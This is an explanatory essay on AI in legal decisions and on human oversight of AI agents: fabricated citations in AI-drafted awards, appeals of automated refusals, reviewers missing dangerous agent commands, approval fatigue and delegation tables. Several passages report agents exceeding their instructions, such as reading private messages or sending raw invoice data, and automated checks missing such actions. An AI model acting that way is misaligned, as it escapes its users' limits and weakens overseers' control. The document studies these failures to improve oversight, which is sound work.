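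The slow start makes sense, because a party that expects to owe money has little reason to agree to a faster ruling. The association and the roofer could avoid this problem by choosing the procedure in their contract, before either knows which of them will want to delay.

Consent also makes the award easier to defend. Countries that have joined the New York Convention enforce foreign awards, but Akin Gump warns that a losing party might argue that an AI-drafted award was not "made by arbitrators" or that it offends public policy. The parties' agreement and the human arbitrator's signature both weaken these arguments, though the signature helps less if the arbitrator did little more than sign.

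### An award that rested on invented cases

The parties in the Quebec case had not agreed to any use of AI. Osman, a care centre, claimed about C$1.2 million from a Montreal health authority for beds it had kept available. Their agreement gave Osman 90 days to send a notice of disagreement, but Osman sent it almost three years after the authority's final refusal. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as late.

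None of the sources that Jeanniot cited for his own legal reasoning supported it. One article could not be found, three court decisions did not exist, and a reference to an arbitration award led to an unrelated case. Justice Martin Sheehan set the award aside on 22 April 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind.

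Sheehan overturned the award because he concluded that Jeanniot had probably delegated his authority and failed to check the result. The parties had chosen Jeanniot from a list of ten arbitrators and were entitled to have him decide. An arbitrator must also keep the deliberations secret, so that the award reflects nobody else's opinion. Sheehan did not find that the award was wrong. Quebec courts can't overturn an award for a legal mistake, and the province's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement. Sheehan ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

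That conclusion goes slightly further than the evidence. The invented cases show that nobody checked the citations, but Jeanniot might have reached his own view first and then asked a chatbot for support. Sheehan's reasoning partly covers this possibility, because he thought reading the cases more carefully might have made the arbitrator reconsider.

The Quebec Superior Court left room for arbitrators to use AI. Sheehan accepted its help with research, translation and citations, and said that an award might survive if the arbitrator used AI only slightly or on a minor issue. Some of his general objections are already dated. For example, he described programs as following rigid logic towards a predetermined result, which is true of a formula like Robodebt's but not of a language model. His argument about delegation doesn't depend on that description, because it would apply equally to an arbitrator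 who secretly let a brilliant colleague write the award.

### Three remedies for invented law

India's Supreme Court took a stricter position in July 2026, holding that a ruling based on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if those precedents did not affect the outcome. This rule is easy to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check their sources. However, someone who rightly won may have to pay for a second hearing because the ruling cited one invented precedent.

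The High Court of South Africa took a third approach in *FJL v TGO* (2026). An acting judge had ordered that two children stay at their private school while their father pursued an appeal. The judgment had 11 agreed discrepancies, including misattributed quotations, wrong citations and a case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", that did not exist. Two of the three appeal judges upheld the order and declined to discuss AI.

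The third, Justice Ingrid Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately. She did not find that the acting judge had used AI, since he had not yet been heard on the matter. She wrote that she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to have a court decide the dispute if she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker. She then applied real law to the facts and reached the same order.

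Reconsidering the case was the best remedy for the children, who would otherwise have had to wait for another hearing to learn where they would go to school. The appeal judges could do this because they had the power to decide the case afresh, which the court in Quebec did not.

Opperman also explained that a judge's invented citation is worse than a lawyer's because the other side can check a lawyer's sources before the ruling, while nobody can check the judge's until afterwards. She decided to send her judgment to the body that regulates South African lawyers so that it could investigate.

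### Assistance or delegation?

Judges and arbitrators relied on assistants long before AI. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls drafting an arbitration award in 1999 as a trainee, under the arbitrator's direction. The losing side discovered this from the bill and went to court. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work. The court said the question was whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

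This test works for AI too, but outsiders will find it hard to apply. If an arbitrator let a model decide and then checked every citation, the award would contain no invented citations like those in the Quebec case. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone would detect excessive reliance without such errors. As models invent fewer cases, courts will have less evidence of delegation even if it becomes more common.

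Disappointed parties may also suspect that AI was used when it wasn't. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the plaintiff accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. An arbitrator can reduce such suspicion by telling the parties in advance which tools they will use and for what, and the AAA's guidance requires disclosure.

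Suing a US judge for relying on AI to decide a case is unlikely to help. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man alleged that a Nevada state judge had relied "wholly" on AI to rule against him. A federal court dismissed the claim on 12 August 2026. US judges are immune from such lawsuits, even for malicious acts, as long as the act was judicial and they did not completely lack jurisdiction. The court held that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, so the alleged use of AI made no difference. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, points out that nothing in the decision supports the allegation.

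Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* notes that the ruling does not establish that judges may hand cases to AI. Immunity from lawsuits doesn't prevent an appeal of the judge's decision, but it does remove one way to hold a person accountable for a decision made by a machine.

### Rules for courts and tribunals

Some tribunals have promised to keep AI out of their decisions. The Canada Industrial Relations Board's *Policy Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by the Board* (March 2026) states that Board members do not use automated decision-making tools or generative AI "to render their decisions". It also states that members are fully responsible for their reasoning and that each decision reflects their own analysis of the evidence and the law.

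The promise clearly covers the ruling, but it less clearly covers the work that comes before it. A member who asks a chatbot to summarise 400 pages of evidence has not used it to render a decision in the narrow sense, but if the summary leaves out the most important letter, the member's own analysis will too. Parties also have to take it on trust that the statement describes what the Board does.

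The EU's AI Act permits AI in courts under conditions. It classes a system as high-risk if judicial authorities, or others on their behalf, use it to help research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. Systems used "in a similar way" in alternative dispute resolution are also high-risk, so an AI arbitrator offered in Europe could qualify. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not high-risk.

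A recital in the AI Act says that AI may support judges but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital is not itself a prohibition, and the Act's binding duties, which the EU has postponed to December 2027, concern matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. If a court wanted to replace its judges with AI, the first legal obstacle would probably be its own country's law on who may be a judge, rather than the AI Act.

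### How fair a robot judge seems

Opperman and Sheehan both worried that machine rulings would damage public confidence in courts. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022), tested how people would react to such rulings. Participants read about a consumer refund, a bail decision or a criminal sentence and rated how fair the procedure was. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether there was a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to interpret.

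People rated the human judge as fairer than the AI judge on average. But hearings and interpretable decisions improved the ratings, and an AI judge that offered both was rated about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. This matters for crowded courts and benefit offices, where a human decision may well come as a short form letter from someone the applicant never met.

Human judges had the advantage mainly because people believed they were more accurate and thorough. Doubts about whether the AI would let people speak or understand their point of view mattered less. If so, much of the gap could close as people come to trust the accuracy of machines, and the preference for a human judge would be more a reason to delay automation than to rule it out permanently.

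However, the participants had nothing at stake, and someone who has just lost custody of a child may feel differently. The experiments also took place before most people had used a chatbot.

### Models against judges

For *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and how clearly precedent supported the lower court. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the portrayal of the defendant did not. The opposite was true of the judges. Law students had earlier responded as GPT-4o did. Attempts to make the model decide more like a judge failed.

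The pair's later paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used an experiment in which 61 federal judges had to work out which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5, which stronger models have since replaced, gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges gave it 52% of the time.

So the model won easily on a question with a right answer. That is good evidence for letting software rule on whether a payment met a deadline, but weaker evidence about trials, because the experimenters had already written down the facts. A trial judge has to work out which witness is lying while the lawyers on both sides try to influence the result.

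The sympathy result can support arguments for or against automation. A defendant whom judges dislike would be better off with the model, and a likeable manner should not affect a conviction. But judges who depart from the law for a sympathetic party may be correcting a rule that is harsh in that case. The experiments can't distinguish prejudice from mercy, because both appear as departures from the legally correct answer.

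### Rulings that people can afford

The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Small businesses have a similar difficulty. Arbitrating a small construction claim can cost too much to be worthwhile, according to lawyers writing in Law360.

If the roofer has a 60% chance of winning the $6,000 claim for timber, the claim is worth $3,600 on average. If arbitration costs the roofer $4,000, bringing the claim would lose money on average, so the association can safely refuse to pay even if it is in the wrong. A 40% saving, in the middle of the AAA's range, would cut the cost to $2,400 and make the claim worth bringing.

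Cheaper rulings also help people who bring claims in bulk. According to a 2020 review by the Pew Charitable Trusts, more than 70% of debt collection lawsuits in the US places with data ended in a default judgment, meaning the court ruled for the collector because the debtor did not respond. If automation halved the cost of each case, collectors could file more of them against people who still wouldn't respond. To be fair to both sides, an automated system should therefore check the claimant's evidence even when nobody contests it, which busy courts often fail to do.

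The AAA also offers a Resolution Simulator, which predicts how an arbitrator might analyse a case before anyone files it. For small disputes, this may be more useful than the AI arbitrator. If both sides see the same forecast, they may settle, and because the forecast isn't binding, neither has given up the right to a human decision.

### Is a human appeal enough?

A common compromise is to have software decide first and let anyone who objects appeal to a person. Article 22 of the GDPR often requires little more. This works only if people with good grounds appeal, but most people who receive a bad decision never appeal it.

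In US health insurance, few people appeal a refusal even when their health is at stake. In 2023, private Medicare insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. In the market for individual insurance under the Affordable Care Act, people appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims that year. Software did not make all of these decisions.

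The Medicare figures imply that patients and doctors appealed about 374,000 refusals and won about 306,000 of those appeals, while more than 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged. The unchallenged refusals were probably better founded on average, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean that the insurer was careless, since the doctor may have added a missing document. But if even one in five of the unchallenged refusals was wrong, about 565,000 wrong refusals stood, nearly twice the number overturned on appeal.

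The same problem came up in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, where the parties disagreed about how often officials wrongly ended disability benefits. The reversal rates they cited ranged from 3.3% of decisions overall to 58.6% of those that claimants had appealed at a late stage. Neither is a true error rate, because the higher one overstates the problem if people with weak cases don't appeal, and the lower one counts a decision as correct whenever the claimant gave up. An organisation that defends its software by saying "only 1% of our decisions are overturned" is also counting unchallenged decisions as correct.

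Letting people appeal an automated decision to a person is enough when the stakes are low, they are certain to hear about the decision, and they can contest it in a few minutes before it takes effect. A wrongly refused refund for a $20 shirt meets these conditions, but ending someone's benefits does not. Even if the letter explains how to appeal, the people who most need the money may be the least able to do so. In such cases a person should consider the evidence before the decision takes effect, whether or not anyone objects.

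Organisations can also use a successful appeal to correct the same mistake for people who never complained. If one owner proves that the bank recorded a payment two days late, the association should check whether the same error affected other owners who paid through that bank that week.

The association's fine is small enough for software to make the first decision, if local law allows it. The software can compare the payment date with the deadline, propose the fine and notify the owner by email and letter. If the owner objects and the bank record shows that the payment was on time, the software can cancel the fine by itself. A wrong cancellation costs the 120 owners about 63 cents each. If the software would reject the objection, the fine should wait until three owners who had no part in issuing it have heard the owner and reached their own decision. Even with ten objections a year, this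 would take about ten hours of volunteers' time.

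## How well human reviewers catch errors

Treasurers who release payments and panels that hear objections are safeguards only if they notice when the software is wrong. In recent experiments, people supervising AI agents missed between about 25% and nearly 90% of the bad actions they reviewed. How many they caught depended partly on what the screen showed them and how many requests they had already approved.

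### People supervising AI agents

The largest test used Claude Code, an agent that writes software and can ask permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

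Anthropic makes Claude Code and was explaining why it would let the automated check replace most of these prompts. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. But the gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

The automated check does worse when the danger is less obvious. In an earlier trial described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

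Some harmful requests look harmless on their own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

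The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
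| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

The last screen included a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising it better may have helped too, but with 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than in ordinary work, and people probably search harder when they keep finding unsafe ones.

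Reviewers who search for errors can still look in the wrong place. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete programming tasks with an agent. The participants fixed 28 of 71 defects in the agent's code that the supplied tests did not reveal.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the supplied tests, but often they only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but failed to recognise it.

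Reviewers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In 79% of cases where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. The time they took was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on repairs.

A clearer display can increase reviewers' false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way of presenting a web-browsing agent's work. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and those who missed errors were more confident than before. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.

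### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they think more about a plan than about one in a long series of commands. Some users avoid the requests altogether, and Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

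Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect time pressure more than growing trust.

Similar changes appear in real work over several months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code for public software projects. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on each submission fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The AI agents writing the code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study did not measure code quality directly.

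Seeing a failure can restore reviewers' attention, but perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure. When one correct task came in between, participants fixed one of 11. That group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Automation bias and the prepared recommendation

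People with automation bias follow a machine's wrong advice and overlook problems it did not flag. In both cases, they rely on the machine's answer instead of searching for themselves as they otherwise would have. Experts are susceptible too. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, cites a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, even experienced radiologists were significantly less accurate.

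A recommendation also affects people who do think about the case, because they tend to start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. Psychologists call this anchoring. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which members of the public judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI system. The system's assessment was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Participants judged the third case less accurately if they saw the assessment before giving their own opinion.

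In many public bodies, the software gives its assessment first, and the official then presses one button to confirm it or another to change it, so the official may never form a separate opinion. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagree with a tool that predicts prisoners' reoffending only 3.2% of the time. Yet only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend, and the screen doesn't show officials that figure.

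### Loss of skill

People who seldom do a task without help may become worse at it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopy, an examination in which doctors look for growths that can become cancerous. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found such growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in doctors' effort could explain part of the fall.

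Better software can make this problem worse, because it gives an organisation less reason to pay for staff to practise. In Gan and Gan's mathematical model, an organisation with the best automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails. With a weaker checker, the organisation keeps its staff in practice and detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. These percentages illustrate the model and do not come from measurements.

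Some industries require practice for this reason. To fly a type of aircraft, a US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type in the previous 90 days. A US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to stay active. The EU's AI Act requires competent overseers but doesn't specify how they should stay competent once software does the routine work.

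### Are people and AI better together?

A person and a machine could in principle cover each other's weaknesses. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments to see whether they do. They used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation.

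On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). Together they outperformed either one alone when the person was the better performer, but not when the AI was.

The same researchers repeated the analysis on 420 generative AI papers in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, an average result from the combination would be lower than about 64% of the better performer's results.

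Neither average shows whether a particular sign-off is worthwhile. The experiments varied widely, and many tested people using AI to help with a task rather than people with a veto. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they stop one ruinous payment. AI agents also searched for studies and extracted data for the 2026 analysis, with only small human checks. Still, both analyses show that adding a person to a good system does not always improve it. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which favours giving the reviewer a separate job, such as phoning the roofer, rather than having them repeat the software's work.

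### Reviewing 10,000 actions a week

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a week and 1% of them are wrong. Reviewing each action for 30 seconds takes 83 hours, about two full-time jobs. If tired reviewers catch 30% of the 100 errors, 70 go through.

Now suppose that 200 of the actions are consequential, such as payments to new suppliers, and that 5% of these are wrong. Someone who reviews only those 200 actions, for ten minutes each, needs about 33 hours. If they catch 80% of the ten errors, they miss two.

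Comparing 70 errors with two is misleading, though, because nobody now reviews the other 9,800 actions, which contain 90 errors.

| | Review everything quickly | Review 200 actions properly |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 83 | 33 |
| Consequential errors that pass | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Routine errors that pass | 63 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| All errors that pass | 70 | 92 |

Selective review stops five more consequential errors but misses 27 more routine ones. The errors it misses therefore cost less in total if a consequential error costs more than 5.4 times (27/5) as much as a routine one. A $60,000 deposit sent to a thief, for example, costs 5,000 times as much as a mistaken order for $12 of printer paper.

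An 80% catch rate is optimistic because it slightly exceeds the best result in the agent experiments. If the reviewer caught only half of the consequential errors, five would pass, still fewer than seven.

The sorting matters more. If the software misclassified four of the ten consequential errors as routine, those four would get through, along with about one of the other six. If it misclassified seven, selective review would lose its advantage on consequential errors. A request like the one to send the invoice file is easy to misclassify because it looks routine unless the software has tracked where the data came from.

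### The European Data Protection Supervisor's conditions

The Supervisor's paper takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier academic work. Experiments have tested some of them better than others.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Means to intervene | A working way to stop or override the system | Mainly accidents, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which pilots struggled to override the automation |
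| Information | Enough relevant facts to evaluate the decision | Experiments, including the one on approval screens by Hossain and colleagues |
| Agency | The authority and freedom to disagree | Mainly case studies, such as Polish job centres where some managers discouraged or forbade overrides |
| Fitting intentions | A commitment to preventing harm | An EU experiment with 1,400 professionals |

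In the EU experiment, professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system. They were no more likely to follow a system designed to be fair than one that was not, and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer with full power to override the system may therefore still approve unfair decisions that suit the company.

The EDPS also calls for reviewers to have enough time, manageable workloads, relevant expertise and training that includes examples of the system failing. The evidence on training is mixed. The EDPS cites research in which exposure to failures reduced automation bias, while Gan and Gan cite a review in which training and instructions did not prevent it.

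None of the experiments described here tested all four conditions together. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses controlled and mostly artificial checking tasks. Even an organisation that appears to meet every condition has to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. That person shields the system and the company behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields passengers from the force of a crash.

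In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone and that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers stayed attentive. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge the company.

The driver was clearly at fault, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly. She had to watch a machine that almost always works, then take over within seconds when it failed. The EDPS quotes Elish, who writes that people who "must jump into an emergency situation at the last minute" tend to perform poorly.

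Office workers can end up in the same position. If a treasurer has to approve 400 payments in an evening and one of them goes to a thief, the treasurer's name will be on the record of that payment. Dismissing the treasurer would leave the next one with the same workload. Whoever answers for the loss should be someone who could have changed the system, such as the person who set the number of approvals.

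### Does weak review justify full automation?

Anthropic's experiment provides a strong argument for removing people from routine approvals. The automated check blocked 937 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six dangerous commands that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught just 5% of the dangerous commands the check missed, compared with 13.6% of all dangerous commands, so the two tended to miss the same ones, much as AI checkers do.

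However, the result concerns people clicking through prompts during other work, so it is weak evidence about a board member who spends an hour on one contract. Weak review can also be a reason to improve the process, review fewer decisions, or forbid some actions outright. If a purchasing agent cannot pay new accounts, for example, the organization doesn't have to rely on a tired treasurer to notice that an account number is new.

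Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies may do harm by letting governments justify using flawed algorithms with a safeguard that doesn't work. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. If they can't, Green argues, they shouldn't use the algorithm.

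In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the person is busy with something else, and when the agent did ask, the group approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. The "never" rules blocked all of those they covered.

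In a third group, a model allowed routine actions and referred the rest to users, including all seven that went too far. Users still approved those seven 46% of the time. Reviewers therefore need to know why a flagged action might be wrong.

### What improves detection

Reviewers can give their own answer before they see the machine's. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants estimated whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made an estimate first and revised it after seeing the algorithm's. In another experiment, people who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal were less likely to follow wrong AI advice if they had already answered. Judging first didn't eliminate automation bias, and it takes nearly as long as doing the task without AI, so it suits the 200 consequential actions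 better than the full 10,000.

Organisations can also plant known errors. Airport X-ray systems insert images of weapons into real scans at unpredictable times and immediately show screeners whether they found them. This gives screeners a reason to keep looking and measures how many threats they catch, which a record of approvals cannot do.

Measuring a catch rate well takes many planted errors. A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 has a measured rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. The errors should also vary in size. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos that contained planted errors. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they seldom changed their own ratings, even when the AI's were wrong. An objection should therefore stop the action automatically until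 somebody resolves it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding pauses at important points. These recommendations follow from older research on automation, but the paper does not test them on people supervising agents.

The residents' association could use both of the better-tested methods. Before opening the software's recommendation, the treasurer would write down how much is due under the contract and to whom. Another board member would add a false invoice to the queue at irregular intervals, after making sure the bank could not pay it. If the treasurer approved several of these, the board should first reduce the number of invoices the treasurer has to check.

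## How organisations decide what stays human

The board has to decide which invoices need a person before it can shorten the treasurer's queue. Organisations usually settle such questions with a list of things AI must never do, a risk score, a grid, or a table of spending limits. Most organisations need more than one of these.

### "Never" lists

The simplest method is a short list of prohibited uses, which Goldberg advises charity boards to adopt in *AI Policy for Canadian Charities*. Typical entries are "decisions about beneficiaries", "staff performance reviews", anything close to legal advice, and any process in which a biased result could breach human rights law.

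Staff can remember a list this short, and many mistakes come from people who were never given a rule. Goldberg describes a volunteer coordinator who pasted applicants' background checks into a free AI tool to summarise them. Nobody had told her not to, and the charity had to report the resulting privacy breach.

Short entries are also vague. "Decisions about beneficiaries" could cover refusing someone a food parcel or choosing which language to write to them in. The entry also leaves open whether software may prepare the decision. Goldberg would let an agent identify job candidates but not offer them interviews. The shortlist does much to determine who gets an interview, though, so a person should read at least a sample of the rejected applications.

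The Canada Industrial Relations Board's promise that its members won't use generative AI "to render their decisions" is in effect a list of decisions never to automate, with one entry. Residents' associations have fewer examples to follow. Lucas's *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of guidelines from a trade body for such associations, recommends that "someone should ensure accuracy" but doesn't reserve any decision for people. An association would do better with rules that name an act, such as "software may not cast an owner's vote" or "software may not uphold a fine", because anyone can tell whether such a rule has been broken.

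### Canada's scoring system

Canadian federal departments have to score any system that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it. The percentage score places the system at one of four levels, and the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* then determines whether software may decide alone.

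| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software |
| III | 51–75% | High, continuing and difficult to reverse | Only a person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | Only a person |

The last column follows the directive's 2023 text, which the government amended on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. An earlier draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the line between Levels II and III and proposed that departments record each human override and use those records to correct the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still describes the human-decision rule the same way,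 but it cites the 2023 text.

Good safeguards can move a system across that line. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for reducing risk, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose a benefits system scores 92 out of 169, or 54%, which puts it on Level III. The deduction lowers its score to 78.2, or 46%, which moves it to Level II, where software may make the final decision. The safeguards may well make mistakes rarer, but they don't reduce the harm to an applicant who is wrongly refused.

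The weighting also means that severe consequences alone don't guarantee a human decision. Questions about the decision's impact carry 52 points, and the type of decision carries eight. A system that scored the maximum on both and nothing elsewhere would have 60 points, or 36%, and would stay on Level II, although a real system would pick up other points, for instance for using personal data. Departments are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one, though the highest would be safer for a question about risk.

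Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers more software than Article 22 of the GDPR does. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even if the system only gives an official a score or a summary. It doesn't cover simple calculations or checks against clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. It also doesn't bind the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes.

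Scoring makes departments answer the same questions and publish the results, so outsiders can dispute them. But 106 questions would be too many for an association that wants to know whether software may issue a $75 fine.

### A grid of consequences and checks

Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, proposes a much quicker method. An organisation considers how serious and reversible a decision is, and how well somebody can independently check it. The grid below has an example from the association in each box.

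| | Weak independent checks | Strong independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious or hard to reverse** | People decide, and AI mainly finds and summarises information. *Choosing the roofer* | AI may recommend or prepare an action, but a person must approve it. *Paying a $60,000 instalment* |
| **Minor and easy to reverse** | A person checks AI's work before using it. *Drafting a notice about the meeting* | Software acts within limits, and people can undo the result. *Paying the usual $300 electricity bill* |

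Sisodia presents the grid as a synthesis of earlier research and has not tested it. The grid fits how cautiously finance firms were using AI in 2024. Two UK regulators surveyed them that year and found that 55% of the firms' AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

The grid's main advantage is that it gives organisations a reason to improve their checks. If the electricity company starts sending meter readings with its bills, the association's software can check the charge as well as the account number, and the association can safely let the software pay larger bills.

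But the grid puts seriousness and reversibility on the same side, and they don't always go together. Blocking an owner's door key by mistake is serious, even if the manager can restore it in a minute. Sending $20 to a thief is minor but probably permanent. It is safer to treat a decision as serious if a mistake would either do serious harm or be hard to undo, as the table above does.

The grid also handles voting badly, because it measures the harm from a wrong decision and leaves out who is entitled to make it. One owner's vote seldom changes the result, and software that predicts an owner's next vote could be checked against past ones. If the predictions were good enough, the grid would seem to let the software vote. Canada's questionnaire at least covers whether a project needs new legal authority. A never list deals with entitlement directly, so an organisation should write down the powers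 that belong to particular people before it uses a grid for the rest.

### Spending limits

An organisation can give an AI agent its own row in a delegation-of-authority table. Organisations used these tables long before AI to list who may commit them to what, usually with a limit in money. For example, the treasurer might approve purchases up to $2,000 and the president up to $10,000, with anything larger going to the board.

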